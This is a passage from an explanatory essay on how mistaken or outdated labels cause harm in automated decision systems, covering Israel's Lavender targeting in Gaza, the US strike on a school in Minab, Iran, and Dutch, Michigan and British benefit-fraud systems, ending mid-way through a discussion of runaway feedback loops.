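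*NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, added testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). A military official replied that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had served only in the first, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported. The IDF also denied using fixed limits on civilian deaths and said that legal advisers and commanders review proposed strikes, according to Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026).

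Later stages could provide the check that the officers said was missing, but only if someone at those stages tested the label. A lawyer can carefully assess whether killing a man justifies the expected harm to his neighbours while assuming that he is a militant. The IDF's objection also fits some of the 2024 witnesses poorly, because two had served in target operation rooms and another described personally authorising attacks on hundreds of homes.

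### Can such tools reduce error?

The IDF describes cross-referencing sources, which can raise precision sharply if the sources err independently, as the second fraud test did for the bank. Despite his criticisms, B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that the Israeli army used it more for speed than accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

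In a highly critical essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that greater accuracy can increase total harm by encouraging more attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, 50 strikes at a 20% error rate would hit 10 wrong targets, while 5,000 strikes at a 5% error rate would hit 250. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the list of human targets held only a few dozen senior operatives. Even if all those labels had been wrong, the army would have misidentified far fewer people than the 3,700 implied by its own sample.

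### When a person's status is in doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. Britain said when it ratified the protocol that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Although the United States is not bound by the protocol, in 2023 the Defense Department added to its law-of-war manual a presumption that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

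None of these texts sets a minimum score. But the presumption applies to each individual, so the 90%, which is an average for a whole list, cannot resolve the doubt about any one person on it. One of Abraham's sources said that officers could proceed without being sure that the machine was right about a person, because "statistically it's fine". In the invented example, a list with 54% precision includes 20,000 people who are only 25% likely to be militants.

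The definition of membership is also disputed. The IDF says that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts only people with a continuing role in the fighting as members. A cook for Hamas's armed wing might be a lawful target under the IDF's definition but not the Red Cross's. A program can only learn the definition its trainers used to label the examples.

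The legal scholar Emelie Andersin applies this concern to Lavender in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). She argues that, if the reports are accurate, officers who checked only that a target was male did not meet their duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, even if they did this only occasionally. She adds that continuing to use a system with known flaws and no safeguards would be unlawful if civilian deaths were foreseeable.

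Andersin also examines the face recognition cameras that the army reportedly uses at checkpoints in Gaza. A correct match can identify a person but not determine their legal status. It cannot show whether they have left an armed group or are too badly wounded to fight, and either can change whether the army may lawfully attack them. A false match may link a civilian to a militant's history, as a second-hand phone can. Andersin accepts that armies could also design decision-support systems to reduce civilian harm, and recommends slowing down decisions and limiting the systems' role where civilians are present.

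*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that concludes Lavender violates humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2024) was more cautious. It found that four digital tools used by the army relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violations.

### The army's list of the dead

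In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified database. The database, whose existence the army confirmed, listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two armed wings. By May 2025, it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so at least 83% of the dead were not on the army's list of dead militants.

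The database leaves out fighters the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group, and the Health Ministry's total probably misses many deaths. The army did not dispute the findings in its first reply. Three weeks later it said the figures were incorrect but did not explain why.

The 83% is the share of civilians among those killed in every kind of attack, including relatives who died alongside real militants, so it doesn't measure Lavender's error rate. Even with a flawless list, 83% of the dead would be civilians if each strike killed one militant and five members of his family.

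The investigation also found that people can assign this status carelessly without any software. The army's Southern Command had earlier estimated that about 17,000 militants were dead, but it had no list of names. A security source said such figures relied largely on officers' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. In one case, Haaretz could verify only 10 of 200 reported "terrorists" as Hamas operatives. These reports appear far less reliable than a list that is 90% correct, which supports the argument for checking names against several sources.

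The database could also test Lavender better than the sample taken early in the war did. Its names reportedly come from documents that the army captured from the two groups, so analysts could check each person on Lavender's list against it. The journalists obtained only the totals, so they could not make that comparison.

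## Targeting buildings: the out-of-date label in the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American military records listed the building as part of a naval base. Unlike Lavender's labels, which were uncertain from the start, this one was correct when analysts entered it. It became outdated because the building was turned into a school and nobody changed the record.

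Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, though President Trump said in June that he didn't think they were. As of early December, there were no reports that the Pentagon had published its full investigation. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

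### From naval base to school

The building stood on a block used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the building changed between 2013 and 2016. By the end of that period, a fence divided it from the base, the watchtowers were gone, and the public could come in through three entrances. The asphalt had markings for a sports field, and the walls were blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

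In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used the old record to create coordinates for the strike.

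| Date | What happened | Status in the target database |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A satellite image shows the building inside the base | Military |
| 2016 | An image shows a fence and a separate entrance | Military |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Military |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in an unconnected tool | Military |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the site several more times | Military |
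| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of children in the schoolyard | Military |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Military |

Old imagery may not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but the school's markings were already visible in 2018. If both dates are right, even the outdated imagery showed a school. An analyst who opens such imagery to confirm the position of a naval building may pay little attention to the paint on the ground. The repeated reviews would then form a confirmation cascade.

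The early accounts also disagreed about what the label was. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building. Later reports consistently describe an old record of a Revolutionary Guard naval site.

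Part of that record may still have been correct. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that in May a US commander called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. If so, the base was still a military site, but the record of which buildings belonged to it was out of date. The school's status would then have been inferred from the compound around it, much as the status of Ana's flatmates was inferred from her address.

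### How many people died

The most detailed count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Airwars spent months identifying victims and named 157: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children.

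Iranian figures are higher. CNN attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, but the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for everyone killed. Iranian officials have cited more than 175 children and teachers. A letter from 25 US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), combines a figure of about 120 children with a total of at least 175.

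Independent researchers had no access to the site, Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and many of the bodies were unrecognisable. Even the number of missiles is uncertain. The UN mission counted two, Just Security's analysis describes three, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

### How labels go out of date

A database can become less accurate even if nobody enters anything wrong. Suppose that every label is right on the day an analyst makes it, that a fixed share d of sites change use each year, and that nobody updates the records. After t years, the share of wrong labels is

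1 − (1 − d)ᵗ

If 1% of correct labels became wrong each year (an invented rate), about 904 of every 1,000 labels would still be correct after ten years (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904), and about 96 would be wrong. The table gives the number of wrong labels per 1,000 for this and two other invented rates.

| Age of the labels | 0.2% change use each year | 1% change use each year | 3% change use each year |
|---|---|---|---|
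| 1 year | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 years | 10 | 49 | 141 |
| 10 years | 20 | 96 | 263 |
| 20 years | 39 | 182 | 456 |

Target records can realistically be ten or more years old. Several of the records for Iran were older than that, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. The rate at which sites change use is unknown, and it surely differs between, say, a missile silo and a barracks on the edge of a growing town. A change can also leave a site military, as when a barracks becomes an ammunition store.

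The model also shows why an old accuracy test is weak evidence that labels are still correct. If a check found 99% of the labels correct when analysts made them, and 1% of sites change use each year, about 90% are still correct ten years later. Lavender's 90% figure could go out of date because officers lowered the cut-off, but here accuracy falls only because sites change use over time.

A recent photograph of a site, properly examined, is far more informative than the age of its record. Suppose playground markings appear at half of the sites that have changed use but at only one in 200 of those that are still military. Seeing the markings multiplies the odds of a change by 100, from 96:904 to about 10.6:1, so the probability that the label is wrong rises from 9.6%, the average for old labels, to 91%.

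### Two databases and an unread note

The case centres on the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, is responsible for it. An automated successor called MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in MIDB. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

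Because of this gap, the 2019 note had no effect. The analyst recorded a correct finding, but the people who developed targets had no automatic way to receive it. This is the reverse of the problem Sculley and colleagues warned about, in which undeclared consumers use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A US official told the Associated Press that the target developers did not know the building was a school. The analyst may reasonably have assumed that writing the change down was enough.

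In a well-known precedent from 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes also had the wrong location for the embassy, which had moved. China rejected the explanation that the attack was an accident.

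### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The military's software flagged the records as old. CNN reported in July that the target-development database had built-in alerts for users to re-verify the intelligence on some Iranian sites. Only a senior officer could add such a target to a strike list. CNN's three sources said senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts for reasons of "expediency", and two of them said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which summarizes the CNN story, says that both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings.

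Analysts could not update every record before the war, so they prioritized moving targets, places likely to be hit first, and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces. They treated fixed facilities as less urgent, so they did not update the record for the site beside the school.

The order has some logic, because a missile launcher can drive away overnight and a building can't. But a building's use can change, and a small yearly risk adds up. If, for example, a launcher had a 10% chance of moving each day and a building had a 1% chance of changing use each year, a day-old record of the launcher's position would be wrong 10% of the time. A ten-year-old record of the building's use would be wrong nearly as often.

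Officers could also come to see the alerts as a nuisance. If every ten-year-old record triggers an alert, and 96 in 1,000 of these records are wrong, more than nine in ten alerts are for sites whose status has not changed. An officer who investigates 20 of them may well find nothing. An alert indicates only that nobody has checked recently, and it looks the same for a school as for a working missile base.

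American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking a site takes half an hour, rechecking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours of work, or 20 hours each for 25 analysts. According to the senators' letter, the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there may have been time to do this. Half an hour might not be enough to identify a secret laboratory, but a search of Iranian business listings would have found this school, as Reuters later showed.

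#### The other checks

American doctrine includes an optional procedure called *target vetting*, in which specialists check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure.

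Reviewers would normally also look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software could have found the new walls, but somebody first had to suspect a change, and reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record without an older image beside the new one.

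The Pentagon also keeps *no-strike lists* of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. An office created in late 2022 had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. The cuts made an existing problem worse, but they do not explain why the database had kept the wrong label for so many years before Hegseth took office.

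CNN's sources said that the cuts reduced CENTCOM's own team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one full-time employee, and Bloomberg reported that no such specialist assessed the school before the strike. TribLive reported that CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person was assigned to the work but gave no other number. A larger team might still not have reviewed this site among thousands. But civilian-harm specialists look for schools and hospitals, so they are more likely to notice a playground than target developers are, who look for military sites.

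The safeguards in this chain were not independent. Target developers and lawyers worked from the same old record, and the no-strike list was also out of date. According to Just Security's analysis, a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have revealed the mistake.

### What part AI played

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Military staff use it to plan strikes, and it can suggest targets and help rank them. It also includes language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which summarise documents. Maven has cut the time needed for some planning work from hours or days to minutes.

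The first detailed accounts suggested that the software was largely not to blame. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault. The base was a fixed site on a list that the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mainly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program can compare more images and search more public records than an analyst can. Just Security also reported that officials thought an AI error was unlikely, although investigators were still examining the possibility.

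In September, Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the internal review. They said Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day, using records that still described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in the program's recommendations. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

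Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The newsletter's headline makes a stronger claim than its text, which also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to staff working on civilian harm as causes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

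The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to. People created the label and failed to update it, and Maven took it from the military's records. It is still disputed whose job it was to check the label before recommending an attack. If the commanders thought Maven had checked it and Palantir thought the military had, each could have relied on a check that nobody performed.

Officers could also have counted the same evidence twice if they took Maven's recommendation as support for the database record it came from. A recommendation based on new images of the building would have deserved more weight, but Bloomberg's sources described no such evidence for this one.

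David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation. Even if he is right, that does not show how much the software mattered. The person may have checked the site carefully, or may have approved it because it was on Maven's list. Finding out would require records of what the person saw and for how long, and such records may be poor. In March, before the Bloomberg investigation, a US military spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

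Speed probably mattered whichever account is right. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. A program that produces a target list in minutes does not shorten the time needed to find out what a building is used for, so it can leave a small staff with more labels to verify each day.

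### The duty to check what a building is now

The law of armed conflict does not allow an army to rely indefinitely on a building's former status. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective partly by its use, and requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that closed ten years ago does not meet this test merely because it once housed soldiers. When in doubt, armies must presume that a school is not in military use.

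Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Just Security's analysis notes that these rules are widely recognised as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States. American doctrine explicitly states that targeting officers must use current data and review all sources of intelligence, not simply accept a classification that someone else entered in a database.

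"Feasible" depends on the time, staff and information available. An army under fire may have minutes to decide about a building from which someone is shooting, but the school was a fixed site and the United States chose when to start the attack. Commercial satellite images also showed the building's change of use. Just Security's analysis therefore describes the use of years-old data as difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded more firmly in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

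The outdated label could also distort the estimate of civilian deaths, which commanders must weigh against the military advantage before an attack. If they believe that a building is an empty military store, they may expect no civilian deaths, and an attack on a school full of children would then appear proportionate. An accurate record would have changed both sides of the comparison, since the building had no military value and was used by hundreds of pupils.

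Experts disagree about whether the strike was a crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. According to Just Security's analysis, which preceded the reports about bypassed warnings, this crime requires intent, and a mistake caused by old data falls well short of that. Under the American view, a commander's good faith also counts, provided the belief about the target was reasonable.

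The bypassed alerts make it harder to call that belief reasonable, but they do not establish intent, because they reportedly warned commanders that the intelligence was old, not that this building was a school. According to Just Security's analysis, a charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the prosecutor would have to link the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one analyst entered a correct label, another recorded the change in the wrong place, and several later officers assumed that the database was current.

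### What the military changed afterwards

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two took less than a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts usually study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike.

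A US official gave CNN another explanation, saying the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone outside CENTCOM and the agencies involved. The argument for independence is reasonable, since the DIA would otherwise have been reviewing its own data. But Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, even though the findings could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

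The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg's coverage, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The program can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. The changes show that the partners considered an automatic re-check practical, but they do not prove that Palantir was at fault, since a company can add a safeguard against other people's errors.

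The new function still depends on someone acting on its warnings, and commanders had bypassed simpler ones before the Minab strike. Maven also cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. If it flags a building as a school and an officer removes that building from one day's strike list, the old label stays in the database until someone changes it.

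## Fraud detection: labels that travel between agencies and return as training data

The Minab school's label did harm by staying too long in one database, but fraud labels are also shared between offices. One office records a suspicion to decide whom to investigate, and another uses the record to decide who gets more time to repay a debt. Fraud teams also reuse some labels themselves when they train new models on the cases that earlier models led them to investigate.

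### The Dutch fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax office kept a list called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), roughly "fraud-signalling facility". The office also paid benefits for rent, health insurance and childcare, so the list covered claimants as well as taxpayers. *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted half a million "signals" about at least 244,273 people. Some signals were anonymous tips or reports from the police and municipalities, and others were results from the tax office's own fraud-detection algorithms. The list included minors, according to DutchNews' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021).

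Staff sometimes recorded a person as a fraudster without a proper investigation. When an investigation found no fraud, they often did not record that, so the suspicion stayed on the list. Most people on the list did not know they were on it and could not ask for a correction.

For *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), the accounting firm PwC traced what happened next to 9,084 people whom the benefits department had listed between 2014 and 2019. PwC reconstructed 450 files and extrapolated from them. The benefits department had ticked a box called "1x1" for 4,108 of the people listed. It used the tick to mark possible fraud, but the debt-collection department read it as proven fraud. Collectors refused about 1,000 people with the tick either a payment plan based on their means or a debt settlement. PwC thought the tick had probably led to a number of these refusals, but could not say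 how many.

Some collectors were following instructions. PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), an early draft, describes a 2014 work instruction that made presence on the list a reason to refuse debt settlement, so as not to reward fraudsters. It also reports that understaffed departments had blindly trusted each other's ticks.

The label was hard to withdraw. PwC found that about 4,500 employees could read the list in its early years, and that the benefits department had deleted the signals of only 21 of the 9,084 people. It also found more than 25 local copies on drives that the department had supposedly cleared of them.

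### When the size of a debt counted as proof of intent

A second label, "intent or gross negligence", did similar harm in the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. If collectors decided that a parent's debt arose from intent or gross negligence, the parent could not have a personal payment plan. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, describes the rules.

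Suppose a parent owes €12,000 and can spare €100 a month. Under a personal plan, she pays €2,400 over two years. The tax office then stops actively collecting the other €9,600, though for three more years it can deduct money from certain refunds and back payments. With the label, she has to repay the full €12,000 within 24 months, or €500 a month.

To keep the workload manageable, collectors granted personal plans for debts below a certain amount and assessed intent only above it. From 10 to 22 February 2016, they applied the label to anyone with a childcare benefit debt of more than €3,000 for a single year, or with other benefit debts totalling at least €5,000. About 990 people received the label in that period, around 920 of them without any assessment of their case. The size of a debt doesn't show intent, because a parent who misjudged her income can owe as much as one who lied about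 it.

The table shows how the meaning of the record could change along the way.

| Record | What it established | What the next step took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm result or tip on the fraud list | Someone or something had raised a suspicion | A reason to investigate |
| "1x1" tick | Possible fraud | Proven fraud |
| Benefit debt above €3,000 (February 2016) | The office wanted the money back | Intent or gross negligence |
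| "Intent or gross negligence" | In about 920 cases, only the size of the debt | No personal payment plan |

These steps come from two separate investigations, and neither followed one person from an algorithm's score to a refusal. Not every mark led to a refusal. In the cases that Auditdienst Rijk sampled, staff responded to several other risk markers by demanding more evidence from claimants, but were not stricter about payment plans.

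The tax office also automated some refusals. From March 2015, a program prepared statements of debt for people seeking a settlement, and above certain amounts staff did not have to assess the grounds for refusal. In July 2018, a rule change made blame for the debt only one factor to weigh, but nobody updated the program. The office later began reviewing about 400,000 of these letters.

In November 2019, collectors stopped assessing intent for new requests, except where a person had received a final fine for a serious offence or faced prosecution. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €3.7 million over the list, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Of this, €750,000 was for inaccurate data.

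### Michigan: from mismatched wages to fraud

In Michigan, a single program made the whole chain of inferences. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup until August 2015, including some dating back to 2007.

One source of error was that employers reported wages by the quarter, while the agency paid benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 over January and February, loses her job, and claims benefits in March. If a program spreads her wages evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, she appears to have earned $500 a week in March while claiming to be unemployed. Both records are correct, but the averaging makes them appear to conflict.

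People had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds, according to Michigan Public (2016). The state's auditor general found that many people never received notice of the accusation, and that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld.

People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 8% could exaggerate the error rate. The state's own reviews covered people who had not appealed. The first looked at 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review, described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), separated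 cases by whether an investigator had taken part:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages imply about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the cases reviewed. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Investigators seem to have helped, though the program may also have sent them cases with better evidence. Their findings were still wrong 44% of the time. An investigator who received a file that already alleged fraud may have checked only whether the agency had overpaid the person.

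That would fit the agency's explanation. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than the 85% suggests. There is a similar gap in the Dutch figures. PwC estimated that the benefits department found overpayments or undue benefits for 64% of the people it had listed, but this estimate did not cover their intentions. In both systems, staff or software inferred a state of mind from a sum of money, much as a bank might infer from Ana's transfers that she knew she was handling criminal funds.

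### Britain: from a booked flight to a stopped payment

British parents can lose Child Benefit if they move abroad. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, used travel data from the Home office, the interior ministry, to try to find parents who had left without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, investigated the scheme in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

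The data were mainly passenger details that airlines submit before departure. HMRC therefore had to infer that a person with a booking had boarded the plane, that someone with no recorded return was still away, that a long absence meant living abroad, and that living abroad ended the right to the benefit. Each of these inferences could be wrong. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother who was in hospital with sepsis when her flight left. Other parents flew out and came home by ferry. People in Northern Ireland could fly back to Dublin and cross the open land border by road.

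The Home Office had warned HMRC not to rely on the travel data alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs that claimants were still employed in Britain. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants while it investigated, and concluded that 61% of them were ineligible.

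HMRC then dropped the upfront payroll check for the full scheme. The experienced staff it had planned to use were delayed, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Employees made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal assessment of the risks. The search period also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period meant HMRC could stop payments for a child born after the parent's supposed absence.

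The pilot's success rate no longer applied, just as Lavender's reported 90% did not apply once officers lowered the cut-off. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a later payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Otherwise confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
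| Still open | 628 | 3% |

About 14,156 claimants (59%) had therefore lost payments even though HMRC later accepted that they were eligible or removed them from the exercise. In January, HMRC had put the number of reinstated payments at around 17,000 (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

The missing payroll check explains only part of the damage. Stopping payments before asking any questions would have hurt many families with either version of the check. Running even the simpler, later version first would have spared 5,327 claimants, but 8,829 of the remaining 18,467 (48%) were eligible too. In the pilot, which used the more thorough check, 39% of those who lost payments were eligible.

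These figures are uncertain in both directions. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who really had left. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the "ineligible" may have been entitled parents who missed the letter or gave up on the form, which for travellers to most European countries had 14 pages and more than 70 questions.

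HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the decisions and that employees had suspended each payment manually. A person took every harmful step, but relied on a match that they had no quick way to test.

The auditors concluded in June 2026 that weak governance and risk management had led HMRC to stop payments to more eligible people than it needed to. HMRC's internal audit had found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. When HMRC restarted it in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and gave people at least a month to respond before stopping their payments.

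### What shared records can catch

The auditors did not advise HMRC to stop using the travel data. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so an undeclared move abroad can go unnoticed for years. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million despite its problems. In March 2026, a parliamentary committee called the government's use of data analytics against fraud "underdeveloped", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). The estimated annual loss to fraud and error is £55 billion to £81 billion.

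Organised fraud is a particularly strong reason to link records. If 40 people in different towns each file a plausible claim, a caseworker who sees only one has no reason for suspicion, but a program that compares all 40 can detect that the money goes to the same bank account. Missing real fraud can also be expensive. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on probably fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic, although it avoided paying an estimated $43.7 billion more.

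Linking records can also protect innocent people. The payroll check linked two sets of data and showed that thousands of supposed emigrants were working in Britain. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that one of them, who had supposedly moved to Austria, said he worked at Tesco. The employment record gave HMRC new evidence to compare with the flight record, whereas the Dutch "1x1" tick gave collectors only another department's suspicion, which they could accept or ignore but not check.

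### Why only suspects produce labels

The Dutch tax office stored the results of its fraud-detection algorithms on the list, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office also consulted the list in some of its models for estimating fraud by businesses. A suspicion produced by one model could therefore raise the fraud score in another.

Labels can also return through training data. A bank learns whether an account is fraudulent mainly by investigating it, and it mostly investigates accounts that its model flagged. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

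Suppose a bank has 1,000 students and 1,000 pensioners as customers, and 5% of each group are money mules. Its current model gives students higher scores, so investigators check 200 students and 20 pensioners. If the model is no better than chance within each group, they find ten student mules and one pensioner mule. A new model trained on these results, with everyone else labelled innocent, will learn that students are ten times as likely to be mules. Investigators who follow its scores will then check even more students.

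If the investigated customers were typical of their group, dividing the number of fraud cases found by the number of investigations would correct this mistake, since ten out of 200 and one out of 20 are both 5%. But a real fraud model selects the most suspicious customers, and their fraud rate reveals little about the rest.

Selective labels also hide missed fraud more than false alarms. If the bank investigates Ana and clears her, the next model can learn from the false alarm. But a real mule account that scores low and is never investigated enters the training data as innocent, unless a victim reports it. Investigations can also produce wrong labels. If HMRC trained a model on its 2025 results, parents who had not answered a 14-page form would count as confirmed emigrants.

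### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how far such a loop can go. In its model, a police officer draws a ball from an urn each day to choose which of two districts to visit. The urn contains one ball for each past crime, marked A or B for the district where it happened. The officer puts the ball back and, if she finds a crime in that district, adds another with the same letter. For a fraud team, the districts could be two groups of customers and the balls could be confirmed fraud cases.

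Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball for each. Leaving out days when the officer finds nothing, the first three finds might go as follows:

| Find | Balls before (A, B) | Chance that the find is in A | Where it happens | Balls after (A, B) |
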